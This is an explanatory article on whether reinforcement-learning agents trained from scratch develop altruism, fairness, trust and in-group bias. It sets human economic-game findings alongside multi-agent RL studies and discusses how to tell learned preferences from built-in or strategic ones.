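# Whether altruism, fairness and group bias emerge in learning AI agents, and what that could say about human origins

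## Human social preferences and the machines that learn from reward

A social preference is a disposition to care about what others receive, which people show by giving something up. Altruism means giving something up to benefit someone else, with no later return. Fairness means offering, or insisting on, a roughly equal split when an unequal one would earn more in that round. Group bias means treating or choosing others according to their group when group membership doesn't affect the payoff. Economists and psychologists have measured all of these in the laboratory for decades, but they still disagree about how much of the behaviour people inherit and how much they learn. Some researchers now study that question using artificial agents that start from random settings and learn by trial and error from reward alone.

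In the laboratory, a large share of players give money away or reject offers above zero. These results are puzzling because a player who cares only about her own money, and who will never deal with the other player again, should do neither.

### Four experiments and what people do in them

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum of money, and the dictator decides how much to pass to an anonymous recipient, who has no say. A self-interested dictator keeps everything, since nobody can punish her for it and nobody will repay a gift. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was about 28% of the sum. Individual gifts vary widely, with some dictators keeping everything and others giving half. Engel found no significant difference between games in which dictators could only give and games in which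 they could also take money from the recipient. Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed his study in 2014 and, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a register of replications, confirmed most of it but found that the option to take has a significant effect. The 28% average therefore depends on the options dictators are given and shouldn't be read as a fixed amount of human kindness.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a sum of money, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Economists reason that a self-interested responder will accept any positive amount, so a self-interested proposer who foresees this will offer the smallest amount possible. In the first such experiment (Güth and colleagues, 1982), proposers offered 36.7% on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 Deutsche Marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game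 experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4% and a rejection rate of 16.2%. Summarising the experiments, *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that most offers fall between 40% and 50% and that responders often refuse anything below 20%.

Oosterbeek and colleagues found that moving from the smallest pot in their data to the largest, which was worth 17.6% of a country's yearly income per head, lowered the offered share by less than six percentage points. Small sums (the median pot was $10) therefore seem to explain little of people's fairness, although rejections did become rarer as the pot grew.

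Offers are weaker evidence of a taste for fairness than rejections are. An offer of 40% may come from a taste for fairness or from fear that the responder will reject a lower offer, and Oosterbeek and colleagues note that the usual reading combines the two motives. In the dictator game, where the responder cannot refuse, average giving drops from about 40% to about 28%, so perhaps 12 points of the ultimatum offer reflect caution. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different experiments with different people. Rejections are harder to explain by self-interest, since a responder who refuses 20% of the pot in a game that will never be repeated gives up money and gets nothing in return.

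Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995, calling it the investment game. Each player starts with $10. The first mover, or trustor, sends any part of it to the second mover, or trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee then chooses how much to return. A self-interested trustor who expects the trustee to be self-interested too would send nothing, because nothing would come back. Players met only once and anonymously, which ruled out reputation, contracts and threats. Yet 30 of the 32 trustors sent money, $5.16 on average, and five sent everything, as EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* reports. Among the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing and twelve returned more than their partner had sent. On average, the trustors lost 50 cents.

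*Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) points out that many later experiments repeated this loss. People who sent money purely as an investment would be repeating a bad one, which suggests that something besides expected profit moves them. The best recent data complicate that argument. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) reports a version of the game played by 7,236 people in samples representative of six rich countries. Trustors sent 60% of their money, and trustees returned 34% of what they held. The trustee's holding included his own starting 10 units, so a trustor who sent 6 would leave him with 28. If the average return rate held at that amount, the trustor would get back about 9.5 units for the 6 he sent. Still, the amount people sent correlated most strongly with how much they gave in a dictator game, which accounted for 13% of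 the variation. The return they expected mattered too. Sending money in a trust game therefore reflects both generosity and calculation, and the amount sent cannot by itself separate them. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), which collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, also found that people send significantly different amounts when their counterpart is simulated.

In social psychology, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) designed the minimal group experiment, reported in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, so that neither self-interest nor old hostility could explain discrimination. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. Participants aged 14 and 15 estimated the number of dots on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then assigned each participant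 to a group at random and privately told him which group he was in, saying his answers had determined it. Nobody knew who else was in his group. Each participant then divided money between anonymous others by choosing from tables of payoffs, some of which favoured equality, some a higher total for his own group, and some a wider gap between the groups.

Since the money went to other people, a self-interested chooser had no reason to prefer one group over the other. Participants consistently favoured their own group, even when this lowered the total paid out. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup repeated the experiment in 20 countries in 2025 and found favouritism of varying size in all of them. The result is very good evidence that an arbitrary label can change how people treat each other, but it is weaker evidence of a social preference in the strict sense than a rejected ultimatum offer, because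 the chooser gives up nothing.

### Rival explanations

Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, list four explanations that psychologists have given for group bias.

- Evolved modules. On this view humans inherit specialised mental machinery for groups. Tooby and Cosmides proposed that natural selection favoured ancestors who could detect alliances and respond to them; another version has people avoiding outsiders because outsiders once carried unfamiliar infections.
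- Learned identity. Tajfel and Turner argued that people want to think well of themselves. Once a group becomes part of who someone is, praising the group and running down its rivals serves that wish. The wish may be innate, but the theory needs no special organ for detecting groups.
- Power structures. Bias grows out of differences in dominance and resources between groups, and helps to maintain them.
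- A by-product of general learning. People categorise, generalise and warm to what they know, in every domain, and group bias is what these habits produce when the things to be learned about are other people.

The by-product account is the one that learning agents can test most directly, and some human evidence supports it. Hamilton and colleagues gave people descriptions of good and bad acts by members of a large group and a small group. The ratio of good to bad acts was the same for both groups, but people linked the small group more strongly with the bad acts. People also come to like nonsense words and unfamiliar symbols more after seeing them more often, even when the exposures are too brief to notice, which is called the mere exposure effect. Most people see far more of their own group than of others. If they then pick partners from the group they like slightly better, they gain more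 experience of it, and a small initial difference can grow into a large one.

These explanations can all be true together, as Köster and colleagues say. The minimal group experiment does little to distinguish between them, because an evolved alliance detector, a wish for self-esteem and an overgeneralised habit would each lead people to behave roughly as the participants did. It is evidence against power as a complete explanation, because groups that an experimenter made up minutes earlier have no history of domination.

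The same dispute arises over altruism and fairness. A person who gives to a stranger in a dictator game may have inherited a disposition to give. Or she may have learned, over years of dealing with people she would meet again, that generosity tends to be returned, and kept the habit in a laboratory game where it can't be. Zheng and colleagues review theoretical work that attributes fairness to reputation, empathy, spite and population structure, while Henrich (2000) argued from ultimatum games in the Peruvian Amazon that culture shapes what people offer. Most of the theoretical models assume that individuals copy whichever neighbours earn more. This is doubtful for people, who can usually see what others do but often not what they earn. An alternative is to let each individual learn from the consequences of its own choices.

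### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step, the learner, or agent, receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then returns a number (the reward) and a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. For an agent that plays the responder in a repeated ultimatum game, the state might be what both players did in the last round, the actions are to accept or refuse, and the reward is the agent's share of the money.

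Q-learning, the method behind many of the simplest experiments, stores the policy in a table with one row for each state and one column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. Usually the agent takes the action with the highest entry in the current row. With a small probability, often 1%, it picks at random instead, because an action it never tries is an action it can never learn about. After each round it revises the entry it has just used. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give the rule, here with r for the reward and s′ for the new state:

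Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The bracket on the right adds the reward just received to the best value the agent expects from the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards this new estimate. An agent with α near 1 relies almost entirely on the last round, while one with α near 0 changes its estimates slowly, so earlier rounds still affect them. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to an immediate one.

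To see how the rule works, suppose the pot is 1, the proposer always offers 0.3, the responder always accepts, all entries start at 0, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The entry for accepting is 0.03 after one round and about 0.06 after two, and it eventually settles at 3, which is 0.3 divided by (1 − γ). Now suppose that a single refusal would persuade this proposer to offer 0.5 in every later round. Refusing brings nothing now, but the later offers are worth 4.5 today, so an agent that has discovered this will refuse. If γ is 0.5 instead, accepting is worth 0.6 and refusing is worth 0.5. The two choices are worth the same when γ is 0.6.

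That agent turns down a low offer because refusal raises its later income, not because it cares about equality. It would stop refusing if the experimenter ended the game after one round. This is strategic behaviour, meaning kind or fair conduct that benefits the agent later and disappears when that benefit is removed. To an observer during training, it can look exactly like a human responder's objection to a bad deal.

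Tables work when there are few states. In the ultimatum experiments of Zheng and colleagues, each player has two tables, one for each role, and each table has nine rows and three columns. But even a small picture, such as a ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares, has 2 to the power of 100 possible arrangements, which is far too many for a table. An agent using a table would also learn nothing about one arrangement from seeing a nearly identical one.

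Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a many-layered neural network. The network takes in the state, which may be the raw pixels of a game screen, and transforms it layer by layer until the last layer gives a value for each action or a probability of taking it. The output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. These start out random, so the agent acts aimlessly at first, and the learning algorithm then shifts them in the direction that would have led to more reward. In deep Q-learning, the network estimates the same quantity as the table did. Policy-based methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of scoring each action, and actor-critic methods train one part to act and another to estimate how well the agent is doing.

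The network allows the agent to generalise. It produces similar outputs for situations that look alike, so an agent that has profited from meeting one red figure will tend to approach the next one too, without being told that colour is a category. This matters a great deal for research on group bias, because a researcher who gives the agent a table with separate rows for "red" and "blue" has already done the categorising for it.

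### Why several learners are harder than one

The theory behind the update rule assumes that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next (the Markov property), and that these probabilities do not change over time. Both assumptions hold for a maze but fail for another learning agent, because its actions depend on its own table or network, which the first agent cannot see and which changes after every round.

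The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect, illustrates the difficulty. In one version from the review by Zheng and colleagues, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.2 and the cooperator loses 0.2. Suppose an agent has correctly learned that cooperating brings 1, but its partner then tries defection at random, gets 1.2, and keeps defecting. If the first agent has a learning rate of 0.1, gives no weight to future rewards and estimates the value of defection at 0, it keeps cooperating for 18 rounds before its estimate for cooperation drops below zero. During those rounds, its partner learns that defection brings 1.2, an estimate that becomes outdated once the first agent starts defecting too.

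A single agent learning in a fixed environment has a best policy to find, but when several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others have learned so far, and more than one outcome may be stable. Zheng and colleagues saw this in agents playing the ultimatum game. A responder getting low offers sometimes held out for half. In some runs the proposer gave in and the pair settled on equal splits. In others the proposer did not, and the pair settled on low offers, which the responder went back to accepting. The rules and learning parameters were the same in both cases. Because a single run can be very misleading, Zheng and colleagues averaged their results over 100 runs.

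### Why start with an agent that knows nothing

Everyone who takes part in a dictator game or a minimal group experiment brings both a brain that evolution shaped and years of experience with other people. Experimenters can create groups without history or meaning, but they can't remove what participants have already learned about groups. The 14-year-olds who favoured fellow admirers of Klee had spent their lives in families, school classes and teams, where backing one's own side is often an advantage. Köster and colleagues point out that experience of groups in the world might equally have caused the minimal group effect in the laboratory, which psychologists have often read as a sign of an innate tendency that causes bias in the world.

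Studying from-scratch agents can avoid this problem. These agents, which some papers call "tabula rasa", start with random weights and receive no human data and no reward for helping others. Their designer knows their whole history and can repeat the training with any one part changed. Köster and colleagues, for instance, trained agents in two colours that had no bearing on reward and then let them choose a partner. If such agents come to prefer their own colour, the cause cannot be an inherited alliance detector, a wish for self-esteem or a memory of old conflicts, because the agents have none of these.

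That would support a sufficiency claim, meaning that a mechanism can produce a behaviour, but would leave open whether it does so in people. The agents also don't learn entirely from scratch, because the designer still chooses the game, the payoffs, the network, the learning rate and the discount factor. In the refusing responder's case, changing the discount factor alone can turn an agent that accepts whatever it is offered into one that holds out for half.

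## How to tell a learned preference from a built-in or strategic one

An agent that gives away an apple may do so because its designer rewarded it for giving, because the gift brings something back later, or because it has learned a disposition to give. Watching the agent in one setting usually won't show which reason applies. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) proves a version of this for agents whose reward is their own payoff plus some weight times the average payoff of the others. An observer who knows that weight and sees one group play an equilibrium still cannot work out what each agent wants for itself, because many different payoffs would produce the same behaviour. Watching every agent in two sufficiently different groups removes nearly all of the ambiguity. An experimenter therefore has to change the agents' circumstances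 and see which behaviour persists.

Economists make a similar distinction for people. According to *Why social preferences matter*, a person with a taste for reciprocity responds in kind to a friendly or hostile act even when she can gain nothing by it, whereas players in a repeated game may cooperate or retaliate because they expect to profit later.

### The test, step by step

1. Define the preference as a costly choice. The agent must be able to earn more by choosing otherwise, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones.
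2. Choose a game that leaves few other explanations. A dictator's gift, for instance, is better evidence of altruism than an ultimatum offer.
3. List everything the designer supplies: the reward, the discount factor, how much of the past the agent can remember, the actions open to it, whether agents share weights, and how the program matches partners. Any of these can produce kind or fair conduct by itself.
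4. Train several populations separately, each from its own random weights.
5. Freeze copies of the trained agents, so that they stop learning, and give them controlled choices. This is a probe. An agent that went on learning would adapt to the test while taking it.
6. Remove future returns, recognition and reputation, one at a time. This means ending the game after one round, hiding who the partner is, and preventing later partners from seeing what the agent did. An experimenter who removes all three together can't tell which one sustained the behaviour.
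7. Run the same probes on an agent that acts at random and on a purely selfish one. A random agent also gives, because some of its random actions happen to be gifts. From-scratch agents already have a selfish reward, so the useful comparison for them is an agent trained only in one-round games, or the best selfish policy worked out by hand.

Removing future returns is hard because a frozen agent may have no way to detect that they are gone. In the previous section, the responder's table gives refusing a value of 4.5 because a refusal raised all later offers. If the experimenter freezes a copy of this responder and plays a single round with it, the copy refuses an offer of 0.3 and gets nothing, as a person who cared about fairness would. It refuses only because its table has no separate row for "last round".

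The experimenter can find this out by letting another copy of the agent keep learning in one-round games. With a learning rate of 0.1, each pointless refusal lowers the entry for refusing by a tenth of its current value, so the agent refuses 26 times before the entry drops below the 0.3 it gets for accepting. A test during those 26 rounds would show what looks like a taste for fairness.

An agent that learns only from its own reward will eventually drop a habit that reduces that reward if it keeps facing the same choice, because the update rule lowers the estimated value of any act that always loses more reward than it gains. In such an agent, a learned preference is a habit that formed where it was rewarded and carried over to situations where it isn't. Experimenters can measure how far the habit spreads and how long it lasts.

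### Where an agent's concern for others comes from

An agent's designer can write concern for others into its reward, which makes it a built-in preference. Selection over many generations can favour agents with helpful inherited settings, and a language model can copy concern from the human text it learned from. An agent can also learn concern from scratch, using only its own reward. Only agents of this last kind can show whether ordinary trial and error is enough, but much of the research on cooperative learning agents uses built-in preferences, and readers can easily confuse these with learned ones.

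### Inequity aversion

The best-known built-in preference comes from economics. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, tried to explain why people exploit a strong bargaining position in a competitive market but not against a single partner, and why they pay to punish free riders. They showed that both make sense if some people care about equality as well as money. For player i among N players, with r for each player's payoff and the sums running over all the other players j, the formula is:

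U_i = r_i − [α_i / (N − 1)] · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β_i / (N − 1)] · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

The number α sets how much a player minds having less than others, and β sets how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, so she minds having less at least as much as having more.

Suppose two players divide 10 units, and the proposer offers 2 and keeps 8, a gap of 6. For a responder with an α of 0.5, accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6, or −1. She refuses, because refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0. The lowest offer she would accept is 2.5, and this minimum never rises above 5, however large α becomes. If she is the dictator instead and has a β of 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10, or 4, while an equal split is worth 5, so she gives half. With a β of 0.4, keeping everything is worth 6, so she gives nothing.

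Because a dictator's utility changes linearly as the gift grows, the formula predicts that she gives either nothing or half, except when β is exactly 0.5. Many people in the dictator's role give something in between, so the formula describes people only roughly.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added these penalties to the reward of deep reinforcement learning agents. The original formula assumes that each player receives a single payoff. In a game that lasts a thousand steps, if one agent eats an apple at step 10 and another at step 14, comparing their rewards at either step would make them look unequal. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards count for less, and let every agent see everyone's total.

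The experiments used two games for five players, in which each apple gives a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when waste fills a river, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean it. Cleaning gives no direct reward, so each agent would rather eat while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and never grow back in an area where the agents have eaten them all. In both games an agent can fine another, in which case the agent loses 1 and the target loses 50.

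Ordinary selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game. Agents that disliked being ahead of others did well in Cleanup: in groups of five, two of them cleaned regularly, and the group earned far more. Disliking being behind didn't help in Cleanup, but it did in Harvest, where even one such agent among four selfish ones could keep the orchard alive by fining those who took too much. However, the fines used up much of what that group earned from the apples.

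When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for inequality, most of its benefit disappeared. A selfish agent in Harvest has to learn to connect the apple it eats now with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, which is hard. Without the delay, the penalty comes immediately, so part of the benefit that seems to come from caring about others comes from earlier feedback.

Hughes and colleagues also built three small games for two agents in separate rooms. In Dictate apples, one agent starts with all the apples and can press a button that sends those it hasn't eaten to the other. In Give apples, an agent that starts with twice as many can add apples to the other's room without reducing its own supply. In Take apples, the agent with fewer can destroy the apples left in the other's room. As expected, selfish agents did not press the buttons. Agents penalized for being ahead pressed significantly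 more often in Dictate and Give, though only Dictate meets the definition of a costly choice, because the agent gives up its own apples. Agents penalized for being behind pressed the button in Take, which hurt the other agent and gained them no apples.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists describe a person's concern for others as an angle, called her social value orientation. Her own reward is plotted on the horizontal axis and the average reward of the others on the vertical axis, and a line joins the origin to that point. The line is at 0° if she has everything, 45° if she has as much as the others on average, and 90° if the others have everything. Her social value orientation is the angle she would prefer.

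McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward:

U = r − w · |θ_target − θ|, where θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

If an agent has 4 while the others average 1, its angle is about 14°, so with a target of 45° it loses w times the 31° gap. At 40 and 10 the angle would be the same, but the Fehr-Schmidt penalty would be ten times larger. An agent with a 90° target reaches it only when it earns nothing itself, so earning more can lower its overall reward even when nobody else is worse off.

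McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. Their equality score runs from 0, when one agent earns everything, to 1, when all earn the same.

| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: group return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: group return | Cleanup: equality |
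|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists earned a lot but distributed it unequally. Although each agent favoured rewards for the others, some agents still had to collect them, and a few came to specialise in collecting while the rest worked for them. Mixed populations with a high average altruism target avoided much of this inequality. Agents with higher targets also cleaned more of the river and more often left the last apple in a patch, although they behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

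### Later versions of the same idea

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, rewarded agents both for what others would earn and for how equally the group would share it. In a two-player version of the game Cleanup where the cleaning action failed half the time, both agents became regular cleaners in nine of ten runs, compared with two runs with inequity aversion alone.

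In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) designed a helper that doesn't need to know what its partner wants. They first trained a "leader", stopped its training, and then rewarded the helper for the variety of situations the leader could reach next. In one game the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open, and in another it shielded the leader from pursuers. When the reward covered only a few steps ahead, the helper sometimes blocked the corridor to the leader's apple, because the corridor was a dead end that gave the leader few choices.

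Franzmeyer and colleagues wrote concern for the other agent into the helper's reward, so the helper did not discover altruism unaided, as the title could suggest. They only changed the basis of the reward from the other agent's apples to the other agent's options. The helper also earned nothing from apples, so it gave up nothing by helping, and its behaviour would not count as altruism under a test that requires a sacrifice.

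*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in older formulas such as inequity aversion when agents start from unequal positions. In one example, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but one has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If he betrays a partner who stays silent, he serves five years and she serves three. Inequity aversion then penalises the betrayed partner for being ahead, because her sentence is shorter. Demir and colleagues instead scale each agent's reward from 0 for its own worst outcome to 1 for its best, so the betrayer scores 1 and the partner 0. They report that agents learned to cooperate sooner with this correction in unequal versions of the standard games.

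Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) object in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that the agents of Hughes and McKee can see each other's rewards, which people can't do. The agents in their paper learn to predict their own reward, apply that prediction to what they see happening to others, and use the result in the usual formulas. In Escape Room, a game where some agents must give up reward to pull a lever before the others can leave, selfish agents never learned to pull it, while the best of the new agents reached the highest possible group return. In a Harvest game, agents that saw the true rewards still produced more than the new agents.

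Mohamed and colleagues also ran a control that other researchers could copy. Adding a social term changes the size of an agent's reward as well as its content, and the change in size can itself affect learning, so they trained agents whose added term depended only on their own reward. In the Harvest game, these agents scored highest on a welfare measure that combines total and equality. Without this control, researchers comparing social agents only with ordinary selfish ones could have attributed the improvement to social preferences.

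### Why built-in preferences cannot show emergence

An inequity-averse agent that sends its apples to the next room is still maximising its reward, because the designer built a penalty for inequality into that reward. Training only teaches the agent how to reduce inequality, for instance by cleaning a river. These experiments are good evidence about how a preference affects a group once some members have it, but they can't show where the preference came from.

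The word "emergent" causes some confusion here because Hughes and colleagues use it mainly for cooperation in the group, which emerged from the agents' individual biases. They leave open whether inequity aversion itself could arise if agents evolved. They also reject a shared team reward as a baseline because it would assume away the problem of how altruism arises in individuals. The same objection applies, less strongly, to a penalty for earning more than other agents.

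Agents with built-in preferences are still useful for checking a test. Before looking for learned altruism, an experimenter can run the test on one agent whose reward includes others' payoffs and on one whose reward doesn't. If the results don't differ between the two, the test won't detect a learned preference either.

### Common errors and their signs

Agents are often kind because kindness brings them more reward later. In all ten runs of Wei and colleagues' two-player Cleanup with purely selfish agents, one agent cleaned the river while the other ate most of the apples. The equality score implies that the cleaner got only about a sixth of them. The cleaner still gained by cleaning, because no apples grow if the river stays dirty, but someone who saw only the finished behaviour might call it self-sacrificing. The usual signs that kindness is strategic are that it weakens as the last round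 approaches (if the agent can see how much time is left), disappears when the designer lowers the discount factor and retrains the agent, and fades when a copy goes on learning in one-round games.

A second error is to infer a general disposition from choices among a single set of actions. An agent with an α of 0.8 and a β of 0.6 gives away half of its 10 units when it plays as a dictator. If it has 5 units and another agent has 10, the same agent will press a button that destroys the other's 10, because pressing is worth 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2 and not pressing is worth 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1. It looks generous in the first game and spiteful in the second, but in both it is acting on a dislike of unequal outcomes. An experimenter should therefore test the same frozen agent with several sets of actions, all of which it has met in training.

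Shared weights are harder to notice, because programmers often let all agents use one network just to save computing time. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, mutual cooperation earns each player 1. If two players share one Q-learning table, with no memory and no weight on the future, they end up cooperating nearly all the time. Occasionally one player defects at random and earns 1.2, which raises the table's value for defection. Once that value passes the value for cooperation, both players defect in the same round, because they read the same table. Both then earn 0, the value for defection falls, and they return to cooperating within a round or two.

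Two players with separate tables tend to end up both defecting, because one can exploit the other for many rounds before the other's table changes. Players that share a table cooperate because each is playing a copy of itself, so neither can exploit the other for long. They have no concern for each other and expect nothing in return. If the experimenter copies the table, pairs each player with a partner that learned separately, and lets them keep learning, the cooperation should break down. Mohamed and colleagues avoid the problem of shared tables by giving every agent its own networks and sharing nothing between them.

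Researchers can also overcount their evidence by treating agents from the same population as independent. Thirty agents trained together have adapted to the same partners and may have settled into the same convention, so they are much less informative than thirty agents from separate populations. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of agents n in each population by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between agents in the same population. If ρ is 0.5, thirty agents from one population count as about two independent ones. A very small p-value from a study that trained only one or two populations is a warning sign of this mistake.

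McKee and colleagues rightly count each population once when they compare mixed with uniform populations, using 80 mixed and 12 uniform populations per game. But their finding that agents with higher targets clean more comes from a single, successful population in each game. They adjust for sampling the same agents repeatedly, but this can't show how results vary between populations, so the finding may not hold in others. Wei and colleagues trained every method in their Harvest comparison from one shared random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), so their results can't distinguish a better method from a lucky start. Mohamed and colleagues chose their settings on three seeds, then retrained everything on eight new ones, counting each seed as one observation.

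## Trust between agents that started with no knowledge of people

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *Building Socially Intelligent AI Systems* that artificial agents can learn to trust each other without seeing how people behave. If trust can develop this way, fairness, altruism and group bias might too.

Wu and colleagues trained deep Q-networks, the neural-network form of Q-learning, to play the trust game as trustors and trustees. The agents learned only by playing one another repeatedly, without any data or assumptions about human behaviour. Wu and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, the agents' actions became "qualitatively similar" to those of people in earlier trust experiments. An earlier abstract of the work, *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2022), described the actions as "close to decisions by human subjects". The later wording is more cautious, because behaviour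 can be qualitatively similar even if the amounts differ.

According to a passage from the paper quoted in UNSW BusinessThink's *Building socially intelligent AI*, the agents learned "as fixed partners", and how much they cooperated depended nonlinearly on the length of their memory and the weight they gave to future rewards. In the original human experiment, strangers met only once. A trustee who will meet the same trustor again has something to lose by keeping all the money.

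### When returning money pays

Suppose the trustor sends 10 in every round, the experimenter triples it to 30, and the trustee either returns 15 or keeps everything. If the trustee ever keeps everything, the trustor never sends money again, so keeping is worth 30 in total. Returning half leaves the trustee with 15 now, 15γ from the next round, 15γ² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 15/(1 − γ). Returning is at least as good as keeping when:

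15 / (1 − γ) ≥ 30, which means γ ≥ 0.5

With a γ of 0.9, returning half is worth 150 to the trustee, compared with 30 for keeping everything. With a γ of 0.3, returning half is worth only about 21, so the trustee keeps the 30.

The same calculation works for other shares. If the trustee returns a share ω of what it receives, returning that share is worthwhile when γ is at least ω. The amount sent and the multiplier cancel out.

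A forgiving trustor is easier to exploit. If it stops sending for k rounds after a betrayal and then starts again, the trustee earns at least as much by returning half only when γ + γ² + … + γᵏ ≥ 1. For a two-round punishment, γ must be at least about 0.62. A one-round punishment is never enough if γ is below 1, because the trustee gets 30 over the two rounds either way and gets it sooner by cheating.

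This can happen even if the trustee doesn't care about the trustor, but the trustor must remember what happened, because otherwise cheating would have no consequences. A purely self-interested bargain would therefore depend on both memory and how heavily the agents weigh future rewards, as cooperation between Wu and colleagues' agents did.

### How two agents learn the bargain

In *Decoding trust*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used payoffs in the same proportions and followed the learning step by step. Two Q-learning agents took turns as trustor and trustee. The trustor sent either its whole unit of money or nothing, and the trustee returned either half of the tripled sum or nothing. Each agent had one table for each role, with a row for each of the four possible combinations of the trustor's and trustee's actions in the last round.

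With a γ of 0.9 and a learning rate that settled at 0.1, trust first collapsed and then recovered:

1. For roughly the first hundred rounds, trustees earned more by keeping everything, so they learned to do that. Trustors lost money and stopped sending it.
2. Once trustees received nothing, keeping everything no longer paid better than returning half, and their preference for keeping faded. In this model a trustee chooses one or the other even when no money arrives, so it could switch back to returning at no cost.
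3. Trustors learned to send money after a round in which the trustee had chosen to return, and to withhold it after a round in which the trustee had chosen to keep. Returning now brought in more money, which gave trustees more reason to return and trustors more reason to send.

Trustees eventually chose to return in almost every situation. But when Zheng and colleagues lowered γ to 0.1, or raised the learning rate to 0.9 so that new results quickly overwrote old ones, the agents developed little trust. The later review by Zheng and colleagues describes a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation was highest among agents that gave weight to both past experience and future rewards.

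Zheng and colleagues also varied the share that a trustee gives back when it returns money. If the money sent is tripled, that share has to be at least a third, or the trustor loses by sending. The agents stopped trusting and returning money when the share rose above about 80%, whatever the multiplier. They trusted and returned money at high rates only when the trustee could keep at least half. Zheng and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness "is built upon fairness" and that individuals want a fair division.

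However, each agent's reward contained only its own payoff. The earlier calculation gives an upper limit of 90% for an agent with a γ of 0.9, and this limit doesn't depend on the multiplier either. The calculation applies only roughly, since the agents swapped roles and forgave each other, and it doesn't explain the change at one half. But it shows that a trustee can refuse to give back nearly everything without having any preference for fairness.

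In another experiment, 50 agents stood in a ring and each played with its two neighbours. About 70% of their choices eventually combined trusting with returning. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent that trusted one neighbour did not necessarily trust the other, because each pair reached its own agreement. The agents seem to have learned to trust particular neighbours rather than to trust in general.

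### Trust as an investment

A trustor's decision is simpler if the trustee's behaviour never changes. Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023), in *Towards Machines that Trust*, assume that the trustee returns a share s of what it receives with probability p, and otherwise returns nothing. If the trustor starts with T, sends a fraction f of it, and the experimenter multiplies that by K, the trustor can expect to end up with:

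T · [1 + f · (s · p · K − 1)]

Because the expected payoff is linear in f, the trustor should send everything if s · p · K is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. For example, if transfers are tripled and the trustee returns half of the money half of the time, the product is 0.75, so the trustor should send nothing. If the trustee returns all of the money half of the time, the product is 1.5, so the trustor should send everything. Nobandegani and colleagues prove that the same rule holds in some cases where the trustee returns a larger share, or returns money more often, when the transfer is larger.

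They then simulated ten learning trustors for 20,000 trials each. Every trustor counted how often each amount had brought a return and used those counts to estimate which amount would earn the most. The trustors gradually learned to send everything or nothing, as the formula predicts. A related abstract, *AI Agents Learn to Trust*, concludes that trust "can arise from pure self interest".

The experiment supports that conclusion for trustors, but it can't explain why a trustee would start returning money, because Nobandegani and colleagues fixed the trustee's behaviour in advance. Zheng and colleagues answer that harder question for repeated games, where both sides learn.

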